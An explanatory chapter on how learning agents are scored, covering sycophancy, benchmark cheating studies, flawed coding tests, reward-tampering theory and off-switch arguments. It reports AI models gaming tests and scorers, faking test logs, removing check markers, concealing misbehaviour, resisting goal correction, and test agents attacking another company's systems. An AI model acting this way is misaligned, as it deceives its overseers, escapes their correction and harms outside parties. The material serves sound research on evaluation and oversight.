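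By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback.

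Sycophancy remains measurable in newer models. Phan and colleagues asked models for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a sentence revealing the user's opinion or financial interest. They scored the shift as a percentage of the largest possible shift in that direction. For example, a move from 60% to 70% scores 25 because it covers 10 of the 40 points available. Nine current models scored between 9 and 35 on average.

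### Reward hacking in frontier models

Sycophantic answers exploit people's tastes, and a model that can run programs may also be able to exploit the software that scores it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, described many cases in which OpenAI's o3 and other models changed tests or scoring code, found existing answers, or used other loopholes instead of doing the task.

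The rate depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks the model did it in every run. METR suspects that this is partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks. The harder tasks or the different software around the model could also explain the gap.

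METR looked for these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores. On HCAST, which caps scores at 1, they had another model read the records. People then checked the runs that either method flagged. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two cases, the model reading the records found two more, and the score check alone found one. Both methods therefore undercount, and METR warns that the true rates may be significantly higher.

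Unlike the boat-racing agent from the previous section, which had no concept of what its designers wanted, o3 could often describe what they wanted. After one run in which o3 exploited the scoring, METR asked it whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried four additions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each, and those that told the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as real scientific work with consequences, the model still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. The model may have recognised that scenario as artificial, so METR can't rule out better behaviour when the stakes are real.

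In these tests, o3 got no reward for its scores. METR takes its behaviour as evidence of what training had rewarded, since the tests probably resemble the training tasks. A comparison between related models fits this explanation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model related to R1-Zero that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. The survey also says that one pair of models is only suggestive evidence.

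### Rates in 2026

Two studies from September 2026 cover much newer models. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the evaluation, that it had done so knowingly, and that doing so could affect its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents make changes to real software projects, the violation rate rose steeply over several releases and then fell.

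| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was getting the reference solution from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, because the models did not all have the same access to that history or to the network. The table also leaves out tasks that a model failed, so if a model stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise do, that task is no longer counted. This explains little of the drop for Fable 5.1, however. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the older one still had a violation rate of 67%.

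*CheatBench* used a different method, and its results were less encouraging. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents difficult assignments that implied they should work honestly, such as an interview exercise or a proof to be done independently. In most assignments, a file contained a clue to material the agent was not supposed to use. An agent was counted as cheating if it followed the clue, but not if it only noticed it. Averaged over ten categories, Grok 4.7 had the highest cheating score, 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 11.2%.

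GPT-6 Astra scored 0% in the software category, where the temptation was again the project's history. That score agrees with the table above, but the model scored 90% in mathematical research and 47% overall. Fable 5.1 scored 10% on software and 46% overall. The improvement on software tasks doesn't extend to every other kind of work. This may be because developers had found and trained against that particular exploit, but neither study tests that explanation.

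Small changes in wording can affect how often agents cheat. Unlike METR's instructions to o3, reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially, though they did not eliminate it. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the prompt asked the agent to show "chess ability with other players" instead of asking it to beat the best chess programs. An agent could reasonably have read the original request as permission to use a chess program. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

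For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* advises against combining rates from different studies. Even the unit of counting can change the rate. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its attempts, independently, and makes five attempts at each task. The rate is 10% if a study counts attempts, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if it counts tasks with at least one violation, as Luo and colleagues do.

### Wider effects

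Learning to exploit one critic can change what a model does elsewhere. Phan and colleagues cite two examples. In a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, models rewarded for simple forms of gaming went on to reward tampering, which means changing the process that produced their reward. In a 2026 study, Qi and colleagues trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments, and some of the agents then attacked other organisations' systems, in simulation, to get higher rewards.

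As in the insecure-code experiments in the section on the learning element, narrow training in these studies had effects outside the task. But the researchers built their environments to reward exploits, so the results show that this can happen, not how often ordinary training causes it. The closest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor, according to *CheatBench*, but the agents were also running with reduced safeguards.

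METR's 2025 post raises another concern. If a training task has a loophole, a model that respects its developers' wishes will not use it and may score lower than one that does. Training then favours the model that uses the loophole, and may also reward any motives or habits of concealment that go with that behaviour.

### Repairing the critic

METR warns that penalising detected cheating during training also rewards any cheating that the detector misses. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task gets an average reward of 0.2, an undetected exploit gets 1, and a detected exploit gets −1. An exploit that the detector catches half the time averages 0, which is less than honest work. A subtler exploit that it catches 10% of the time averages 0.8, so training with the penalty still favours that exploit over honest work. METR recommends using the detector to find loopholes and then closing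 them in the scoring software.

Closing a loophole takes more than blocking the route that one agent used. When Luo and colleagues repaired tasks, they found that the protected information could still be reached by another route even after the original exploit stopped working. They therefore had new agents attempt each repaired task and again examined every pass. No attempt on the final versions reached the protected information, and the judges considered every new pass legitimate. These results come from only three case studies, but other groups use related methods. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one agent attacked the scoring of programming tasks while another repaired it, which cut successful attacks on one benchmark from 62% to zero. They also report that Xiaomi uses an agent to search its training environments for leaks.

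A fall in visible cheating is therefore hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same software, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR still found this somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch overt problems. It said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer overt problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

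### Tests that reject correct work

Critics also give low scores to good work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, scores a model's code with tests the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

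In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a program read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

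The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of them honestly, the best possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI found that models could pass some of these tests because they had seen the problems or solutions in training, so a test that is too strict can reward memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it used its knowledge of a later release of the software to supply a parameter that the description didn't specify.

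OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 34.1%. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, some prompts were misleading or left out requirements, and some tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice the share that the automated review found.

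The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. With the lower count of 27.4%, the minimum is almost eight points. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and the solutions that Luo and colleagues found in project histories could explain others.

A test that rejects correct work during training can make the model less likely to produce such work. Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions, but only one happens to use the function name that the test requires. That solution scores 1 and the other seven score 0, so the average is 0.125. The update described in the first section then gives the lucky solution +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. The model learns to guess the name and becomes less likely to write the other seven solutions, although they were also correct.

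### Three scores for one model

Even when a critic detects cheating correctly, someone has to decide how to count it. METR rates models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this number depended mostly on the rule for counting cheating.

METR usually counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most then had no data.

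Counting cheating as failure fairly measures how much honest work the model did, but it may underrate what the model could do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task properly. Counting it as success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for working it out. Leaving these attempts out would be harmless if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but the missing data on long tasks suggest that it was not.

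METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

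## Why the performance standard is meant to be fixed

A critic can fail because its standard was a poor proxy from the start, or because the agent exploits a loophole without changing how it is graded. The agent might also change the standard itself or the process that applies it. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* rules out such changes by requiring the standard to stay fixed and outside the agent's control.

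A learning agent keeps the changes that raise its score. If it can change the performance standard, that may be the easiest way to raise the score. A score raised this way gives no information about how well the agent did its task. The standard therefore has to be something the agent can't change by learning.

Suppose the checkers program from the first section wins half its games and loses the other half. With 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss, its average score is 0. If it learns to win 60% of its games, the average rises to 20. If it could instead change the value of a loss to 100, the average would rise to 100, but the program would still lose half its games.

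*Intelligent Agents* applies the same reasoning to an agent's opinion of itself. If an agent succeeded whenever it thought it had done well, it could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. Russell and Norvig compare this to the sour grapes of someone who fails to win a Nobel Prize and then decides they never really wanted one. They therefore define performance by the state of the environment, not the state of the agent.

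### Where other designs put the standard

Sutton and Barto follow a similar rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. They count anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this test, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles. Rewards are outside it too, even though an animal presumably computes them inside its body. The reward computation defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change that computation at will.

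This boundary limits what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it. The rule therefore lets designers reveal the standard to the agent, as long as they keep the agent from editing it. Drawing a boundary on a diagram doesn't prevent editing, because the agent and the program that scores it may be on the same computer.

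Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, built a fixed standard into his 2022 proposal for an autonomous machine. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a module that computes a single number, the agent's predicted discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of built-in limits on its behaviour. The other part, which LeCun calls the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. In the four-part scheme, the intrinsic cost is the performance standard and LeCun's critic is a value function.

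The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that this architecture might lead to a controllable machine, but only if someone solves a hard problem about the intrinsic cost. Making the cost unchangeable is meant to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour, but someone still has to decide what the cost should measure.

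Even if nobody edits the cost, it can come to penalise something else when learning changes the representation it takes as input. In a slide from a talk by LeCun (2022), each intrinsic cost is a function of s, the system's representation of the state of the world. Suppose one number in s tracks heat near a robot's hand, and the cost rises whenever this number exceeds 0.8. If further learning reorganises the representation so that the same number tracks the colour red, the robot will start avoiding red objects.

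### Agents that would change the standard, and agents that would protect it

Whether an agent has a reason to change its standard depends on which standard it uses to judge the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid where an agent can push three rocks and a diamond towards a goal area. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. If we add a switch that reverses the rule, flipping it makes rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished pushing.

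| Plan | Reward by the rule then in force | Reward by the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch and deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Press the switch and deliver three rocks | 3 | −3 |

An agent that maximises its reward signal compares 3 with 1 and presses the switch, while an agent that judges plans by its present rule compares −3 with 1 and leaves the switch alone. The premise that a learner will change its standard if it can is therefore true of the first agent but not the second.

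Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that most agents with goals would protect those goals from change. His example is an agent that loves books and considers a change that would make it enjoy burning them. It refuses because its future self would destroy books, a terrible outcome by its present goal. He allowed some exceptions, such as an agent that needs the memory that stores part of its goals, or one that can deter enemies by making itself vengeful.

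*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes the argument mathematical for ideal agents that can rewrite their own goals. If an agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time, it will give itself a goal that is always satisfied. An agent is safe from this only if it judges the future by its present goal and predicts how a new goal would change its behaviour. Without that prediction, the agent in the grid would expect to keep delivering the diamond after pressing the switch, so it would see no harm in pressing it and might do so by accident.

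An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistake in it. Suppose the designers wanted rocks all along but installed the rule with the wrong sign. When they try to correct it, the agent expects 1 if they fail and −3 if they succeed, so it has a reason to stop them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count preventing such an update as a form of reward tampering.

A designer could instead make the agent plan as though its present rule will never change. Because this agent ignores future changes to the rule, it has no reason to resist the correction, but it also takes no care to avoid pressing the switch. It may also waste effort by pushing the diamond into the goal area just before a scheduled correction and then having to push it out again.

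A network trained by reinforcement learning may not resemble any of these ideal agents. The reward changes its weights, but the network need not represent the reward or aim at it. For example, the CoinRun agent earned points only for coins but learned to run to the right. A language model rewarded for passing tests might aim to pass tests, win users' approval, or write useful code, or it might have no stable goal.

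Training can still produce tampering in an agent that doesn't plan ahead. Suppose one attempt in a thousand happens to alter the scoring file and scores 10, while honest attempts average 1. The overall average is about 1.01, so the policy-gradient rule gives that attempt a credit of about +8.99 and makes every step in it more likely. But the rule can only reinforce what the agent has already done. If the agent never happens to alter the scoring file in training, the rule doesn't directly encourage it to do so. An agent that plans ahead, though, could work out the advantage of tampering before trying it.

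### Tampering with the reward process

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward the designers intend, the reward function they implement, and the reward the agent observes. An agent can make these diverge in two ways. It can influence the implemented function by changing the program, its output or the feedback that trains it. It can also leave the function alone and falsify its input, for example by hanging a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera that checks for dirt.

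Two of their three examples of changing the reward function draw on real cases. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, so a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. In experiments that Olds and Milner reported in 1954, rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains forgot to eat and sleep. In the third example, which is hypothetical, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own and installs a reward function that always gives the maximum.

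In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent that can place a program of its own between the world and its senses. They argued that an ideal agent would use this "delusion box" if it sought reward, a goal defined by what it observes, or correct predictions of its observations. An agent that sought knowledge would have no reason to use it, because it would learn nothing from observations it wrote itself.

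Hibbard replied in 2012 that designers should define the agent's goal over its model of the world rather than its raw observations. A cleaning agent built this way records in its model that it hung the picture in front of the camera. The model therefore contains a picture of a clean floor and the dirty floor behind it, so hanging the picture doesn't help the agent meet its goal. Everitt and colleagues call the idea creative but note that Hibbard showed only how it works in specific cases. The idea also depends on an accurate model. If the agent builds its model from the same camera and doesn't record that it hung the picture, the model may show the floor as clean.

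Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through the reward function to its reward, the agent can't gain by influencing that function, so it has no instrumental goal to do so. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not be able to gain, so the diagram can't prove that the goal exists.

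This reasoning doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, so the result would hold for agents of any ability. But every missing arrow is an assumption about the real machine. For example, a diagram of a news service might have no arrow from the articles it recommends to the tastes of its raters. The proof would then not apply to a system that changes those tastes. The paper also leaves open whether a trained network would pursue the reward at all.

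In a version of the paper dated March 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. In 2024, Denison and colleagues measured tampering in a language model that had first trained on simpler kinds of gaming. The model rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered tests to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate was low, but the researchers had not trained it on that form of tampering.

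Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would probably discover on its own that it could tamper with its reward. They imagine a device that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the explanation that its reward is the number on the display and the explanation that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

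The experiment may be worth trying even if the agent doubts the camera explanation. Suppose the display usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives that explanation a probability of 10%. If the explanation is right, the card gains the agent 0.4 a step, or 400 in total, so the expected gain is 40. If the experiment takes one step and earns nothing, the agent loses 0.6. Once the card works, the agent does best by making sure that nobody ever removes it. Cohen and colleagues think that such an agent would take resources from people to make that more and more certain, with catastrophic results.

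Their conclusion depends on assuming that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation, and can defeat people who try to stop it. They suggest designs to which the argument might not apply, such as agents that imitate people or plan only for the near future.

The assumption that the agent cares about its reward at all is easier to dispute. A network that had learned to care about the world's condition would have no reason to use the card, whatever it believed about the camera. CoinRun is evidence that training can produce goals other than reward, but not that they will be the goals the designers want. The objection is weaker for systems whose training has often rewarded them for studying the scorer. OpenAI's o3, which repeatedly exploited scoring code it could read, may be one of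 these.

### A standard can be fixed wrongly

If the agent can't change the standard, it can't correct any mistake in it either. Russell and Norvig make this objection themselves. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), they keep the earlier wording on learning agents, which places a fixed standard outside the agent. But in the opening chapter, they describe giving a machine a fully specified objective as "probably not the right model in the long run".

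Unlike chess, driving doesn't come with an objective. A car designed only for safety should stay in the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Its designers have to decide how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers, and they can't easily settle these questions in advance. If they make a mistake in a laboratory, they can reset the system and try again. They may not be able to do this once the system is in use, and mistakes do more harm when the system is more capable.

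A machine that can act beyond the board is dangerous even if its sole objective is to win at chess, because it could blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. The chapter also quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had seen Samuel's checkers program learn to beat its creator. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

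Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues people's objectives, knows that it doesn't know exactly what they are, and learns about them from what people do. One benefit is that the machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which it is, and will switch the robot off if the action is bad. Being switched off is worth 0.

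- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Proposing the action and letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

In general, if u is the value of the action to the owner, then:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the owner decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The two are equal when the robot is sure whether u is positive or negative, so in that case it gains nothing from letting the owner control the off switch.

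The owner's judgement also has to be good enough. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e. Once e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by acting alone, and a robot that wrongly believes e is above 0.4 would also conclude that it should act alone. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) showed that mistakes in such a robot's model or prior beliefs can remove its reason to obey. For example, a robot that assigned zero probability to the action being bad would have no reason to ask.

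The fourth edition's section on learning agents adds an example of an agent learning its objective from people's behaviour. A taxi that doesn't know people dislike loud noise sounds its horn continuously so pedestrians will notice it. People cover their ears, swear, and possibly cut the wires to the horn. The taxi can treat these reactions as evidence about what people want.

Suppose the taxi starts with a 20% belief that people dislike the noise. It expects a pedestrian to cover their ears with probability 0.9 if they dislike it and 0.1 if they don't. After one pedestrian does so, its belief rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, and after a second, to about 95%. A taxi with a fixed objective of warning as many pedestrians as possible would treat someone cutting the wires only as an obstacle.

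The example is consistent with the rule about a fixed standard if we distinguish the standard from the agent's estimate of it. The textbook describes an agent's utility function, which rates possible states of the world, as an internal version of the external performance measure. The taxi revises its utility function as it learns, but this doesn't change what pedestrians like. If the taxi changes its estimate only in response to evidence, it can't make itself successful by adopting a convenient one. The designers would be wrong to fix the estimate. A fixed standard makes it possible for an estimate to be wrong, and so for evidence to correct it.

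The agent's method of inferring wants from behaviour must still stay fixed, at least for a while. A person who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations are not enough to tell such cases apart. Designers have to add assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those assumptions may be wrong.

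Russell and Norvig point out that people's preferences are hard to infer from their choices, because the mind that turns preferences into choices is complicated, and that people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group. They also acknowledge that almost all AI research, and so almost all the technical material in their book, still assumes a fixed objective.

### When the agent can change what people want

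An agent that learns from people can also alter the standard by changing the people. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If the algorithms do this and were meant to offer useful content, they were already tampering with their rewards without changing any code.

Suppose a reader rates a day of calm news at 6 and a day of outrage at 4. After 30 days of outrage, the reader's tastes change, and they now rate a day of outrage at 9. Over those 30 days, the news service earns 60 points less than it would have with calm news, but each later day earns 3 points more than calm news did at the start. After 20 more days the service has made up the loss, and from then on it is ahead. The service therefore has a reason to change the reader if it plans for a year, but not if it plans for only a month.

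*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. The paper compares eight ways of choosing which version should count, such as using the person's initial preferences or their preferences at each moment. Each one either gives the agent a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be of much use.

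Judging by the initial preferences would protect the reader from the outrage, but it would also penalise a music teacher whose pupil begins by disliking opera and ends by loving it. With the rocks and diamonds, the designers could say which rule was right. When a person changes, the earlier and later selves may both have a claim, and deciding between them takes a judgement about which influences are acceptable, which watching the person's choices more closely won't provide.

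### Higher layers and the final critic

An older answer lets the standard change but doesn't let the learner change it. In *Models of Learning Systems*, the standard belongs to the world model, which a learning system uses but cannot alter. When the system performs badly, its designer tests it on chosen cases, criticises the results and changes its assumptions. The article points out that these are the functions of a learning system, so another program could take over some of this work, with the whole original system as its performance element. A third program could adjust the second, and so on, with the designer as the final critic above the top layer.

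The upper layer of Samuel's checkers program, which replaced useless features of the board, had its own standard for judging how well the lower layer learned. It did not change the lower layer's standard, so the program used layered learning without revising a standard. Buchanan and colleagues wrote in 1978 that nobody had taken layering as far as their model suggested.

In a layered system, the performance standard can be fixed for the part that is learning, while a person or a higher layer can still correct a mistake in it. OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this pattern, because the model could not add sycophancy tests to the release process but the people overseeing it could.

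The layers work as intended only if the lower one cannot influence the upper one for its own benefit. The 1978 article notes that the effects of a change can spread up or down the layers. In the GPT-4o case they spread up, because the kind of user clicks that helped train the model also counted in its trial before release. Another layer would have the same weakness if it relied on the same clicks. However many layers there are, no other layer can correct the top layer's standard, and people apply that standard using information that may come partly from the system they are judging.

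### Models that judge themselves

In some recent systems, the learner is also its own critic. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and then score them out of five. They trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, and the newly trained model wrote and scored the next round. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%.

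The model's scoring also improved, and its agreement with people's rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The win rates are weaker evidence of better answers than they appear, because the average answer also more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. Part of the standard also stayed fixed, since the researchers wrote the instructions for awarding the five points and the model learned only how to apply them. After three versions, it was too early to see where the process would lead.

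In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem several times. They treated its most common answer as correct and rewarded each answer that matched it. At first this worked about as well as training on the true solutions. With prolonged training, performance collapsed, and the model learned to give the same final answer to every problem.

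Some arithmetic explains both the gain and the collapse. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right about 73% of the time, so the vote is more reliable than a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and training makes the mistake more common. In both cases the reward is for agreement, so answering "1" nine times earns the same maximum reward as nine correct answers and is much easier.

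One remedy they tested is close to the textbook's rule. They took the majority answers from an earlier, fixed version of the model, so the model in training could no longer change its own targets. Training then stayed stable, even though some targets were wrong. They also avoided the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of correct solutions to detect when accuracy began to fall. That remedy needs an outside standard, but far fewer correct solutions than ordinary training.

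The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes a programming agent that rewrites the code for its own tools and procedures while its underlying language model stays fixed. The system tests each new version on coding tasks and archives promising versions as starting points for further changes. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The researchers kept the benchmarks and the archive's rules outside the part that the agent could rewrite, much as the 1978 article recommended.

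In another test, this separation was incomplete. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and even produced a false log of the results. The researchers asked it to fix the problem and wrote a check that looked for special markers in the record of its tool use. One version of the agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and the check then reported success. The agent had tampered with the check's input, leaving the standard and the check's code unchanged. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a full history of the agent's changes.

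The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not control the scorer of the test they were taking. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In August, METR's investigation found that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers, although they did reach the benchmark's solutions.

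Under Sutton and Barto's rule, an agent may know everything about how its score is computed, so learning about the scorer doesn't count as tampering. But these agents broke into another company's systems to learn about it. Cohen and colleagues had predicted that a capable agent would investigate where its reward came from before interfering. The behaviour METR reported resembles that investigation, but it doesn't establish that the agents would have changed the scorer if they could. METR's finding is also a judgement about motive, which is harder to verify than what the agents did.

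## The problem generator, which proposes what to try

The problem generator suggests actions that the agent can learn from, even when other actions would give better results in the short run. *Intelligent Agents* explains that, without these suggestions, the performance element would keep choosing whatever action looks best given the agent's current knowledge. Russell and Norvig compare the suggestions to scientific experiments. Galileo valued dropping rocks from a tower in Pisa only because it could lead him to a better theory of how objects move.

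Exploration means taking actions that look worse now to learn whether they are better. It lowers reward in the short run, so its value depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. Suppose an experiment lowers reward by 0.5 and has a 10% chance of revealing a method that adds 0.1 to the reward on every later turn. The expected gain is 0.01 per turn, so the experiment raises expected total reward only if more than 50 turns remain.

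### How an agent can settle on the worse option

Suppose a steady option always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky option gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The risky option is better, with an average reward of 0.6. An agent tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far, choosing the risky option when they tie.

The risky option's average stays at or above 0.5 as long as it has at least as many payouts as failures. Its lead, meaning payouts minus failures, is a random walk that starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4. If the lead reaches −1, the agent switches to the steady option. The agent then gets no new results from the risky option, so that option's average stays below 0.5 and the agent never goes back.

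Let h be the probability that the walk ever gets one step below its present position. It may do so immediately, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it rises one step and then has to fall two, and each of those falls has probability h:

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. If h were 1, the walk would be certain to fall below every level, which is impossible for a walk that rises by an average of 0.2 per step. So h is 2/3, and the agent gets permanently stuck on the worse option two times out of three. In 60% of those cases, it gives up on the risky option after a single try.

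The other three parts work correctly here. The critic reports every payout accurately, the learning element calculates the averages correctly, and the performance element takes the option with the higher average. Running the agent longer doesn't help. The agent keeps taking an option it has overrated and so discovers the mistake, but it stops taking an option it has underrated, which means it stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate.

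The language models in Schmied and colleagues' button games had a related problem, because they left many buttons untried. A player who tries six of ten buttons at random and then settles on one has a 40% chance of never having pressed the best button.

### Methods of exploration

**Random exploration.** The simplest method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent in the example keeps sampling both options and eventually learns which is better. It still takes the steady option on 5% of its turns, so it averages 0.595. The method relies on mistakes doing little harm and on occasional random actions revealing something useful. If a reward requires 20 particular moves in a row, with four choices at each, purely random play has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

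**Upper confidence bounds.** The UCB rule from the section on the performance element scores each option by its average payout plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. Suppose the risky option has a payout of 0 on its first try, and the agent then takes the steady option twice more. After four tries in all, the steady option scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 4 / 3), or about 1.46, and the risky option scores 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1), or about 1.67, so the agent tries the risky option again. An option's bonus grows while the agent takes other options, so the agent never abandons one for good. Over a million tries, the rule would take the steady option roughly 2,500 times, compared with about 50,000 for random exploration with ε = 0.1. The formula assumes that payouts lie between 0 and 1, that their averages don't change, and that the agent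 can safely try every option at least once.

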